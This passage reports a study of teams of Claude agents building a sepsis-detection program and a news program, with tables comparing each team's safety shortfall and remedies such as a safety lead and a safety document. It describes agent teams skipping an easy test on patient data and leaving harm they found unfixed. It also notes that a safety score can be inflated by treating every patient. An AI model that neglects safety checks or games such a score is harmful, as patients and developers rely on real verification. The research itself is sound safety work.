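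| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis, in percentage points | Team's shortfall on news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't predict a team's behavior by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

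Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis shortfall to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Yet the test was easy, since a single command ran the whole program on the patient records the agents already had.

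Agents that each calculate expected value could produce the same result. If each programmer thinks someone else is 90% likely to run the test, running it too is worth only a tenth as much. Eight programmers who all reason this way may leave it undone. This is only a possible explanation, because Srinivasan and colleagues measured what the agents did, not what they expected of each other. The agents may also have been following instructions sensibly, since an agent that rewrites other people's work unasked can do harm too.

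The next table shows how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the share of the gain statistically explained by whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
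| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change anyone's code. The safety document set out safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often teams tested the program, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Combining the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

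Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The group chat helped some models, but its average gain could be due to chance.

The evidence that missing checks caused the shortfall is weaker than the evidence that the remedies worked. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the arrangements but could not control whether a team ran the test. Another Claude model, which was shown each run's final result, classified the transcripts by whether an agent had tested the program or noticed harm. On the news task, checking and fixing explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance.

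A higher safety score also doesn't always mean better judgment. A program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everyone, at $4,000 per patient, when treating only the 28 who need it would cost an average of $1,480. In practice, a team that discovered its goals were incompatible should ask the hospital which matters more, but the experiment did not test whether agents would do that.

According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec forbids a model from getting around a restriction by delegating the act to someone else. The sepsis teams needed someone assigned to run the test, and this rule would not have helped them because the agents could leave the test undone without breaking any restriction.
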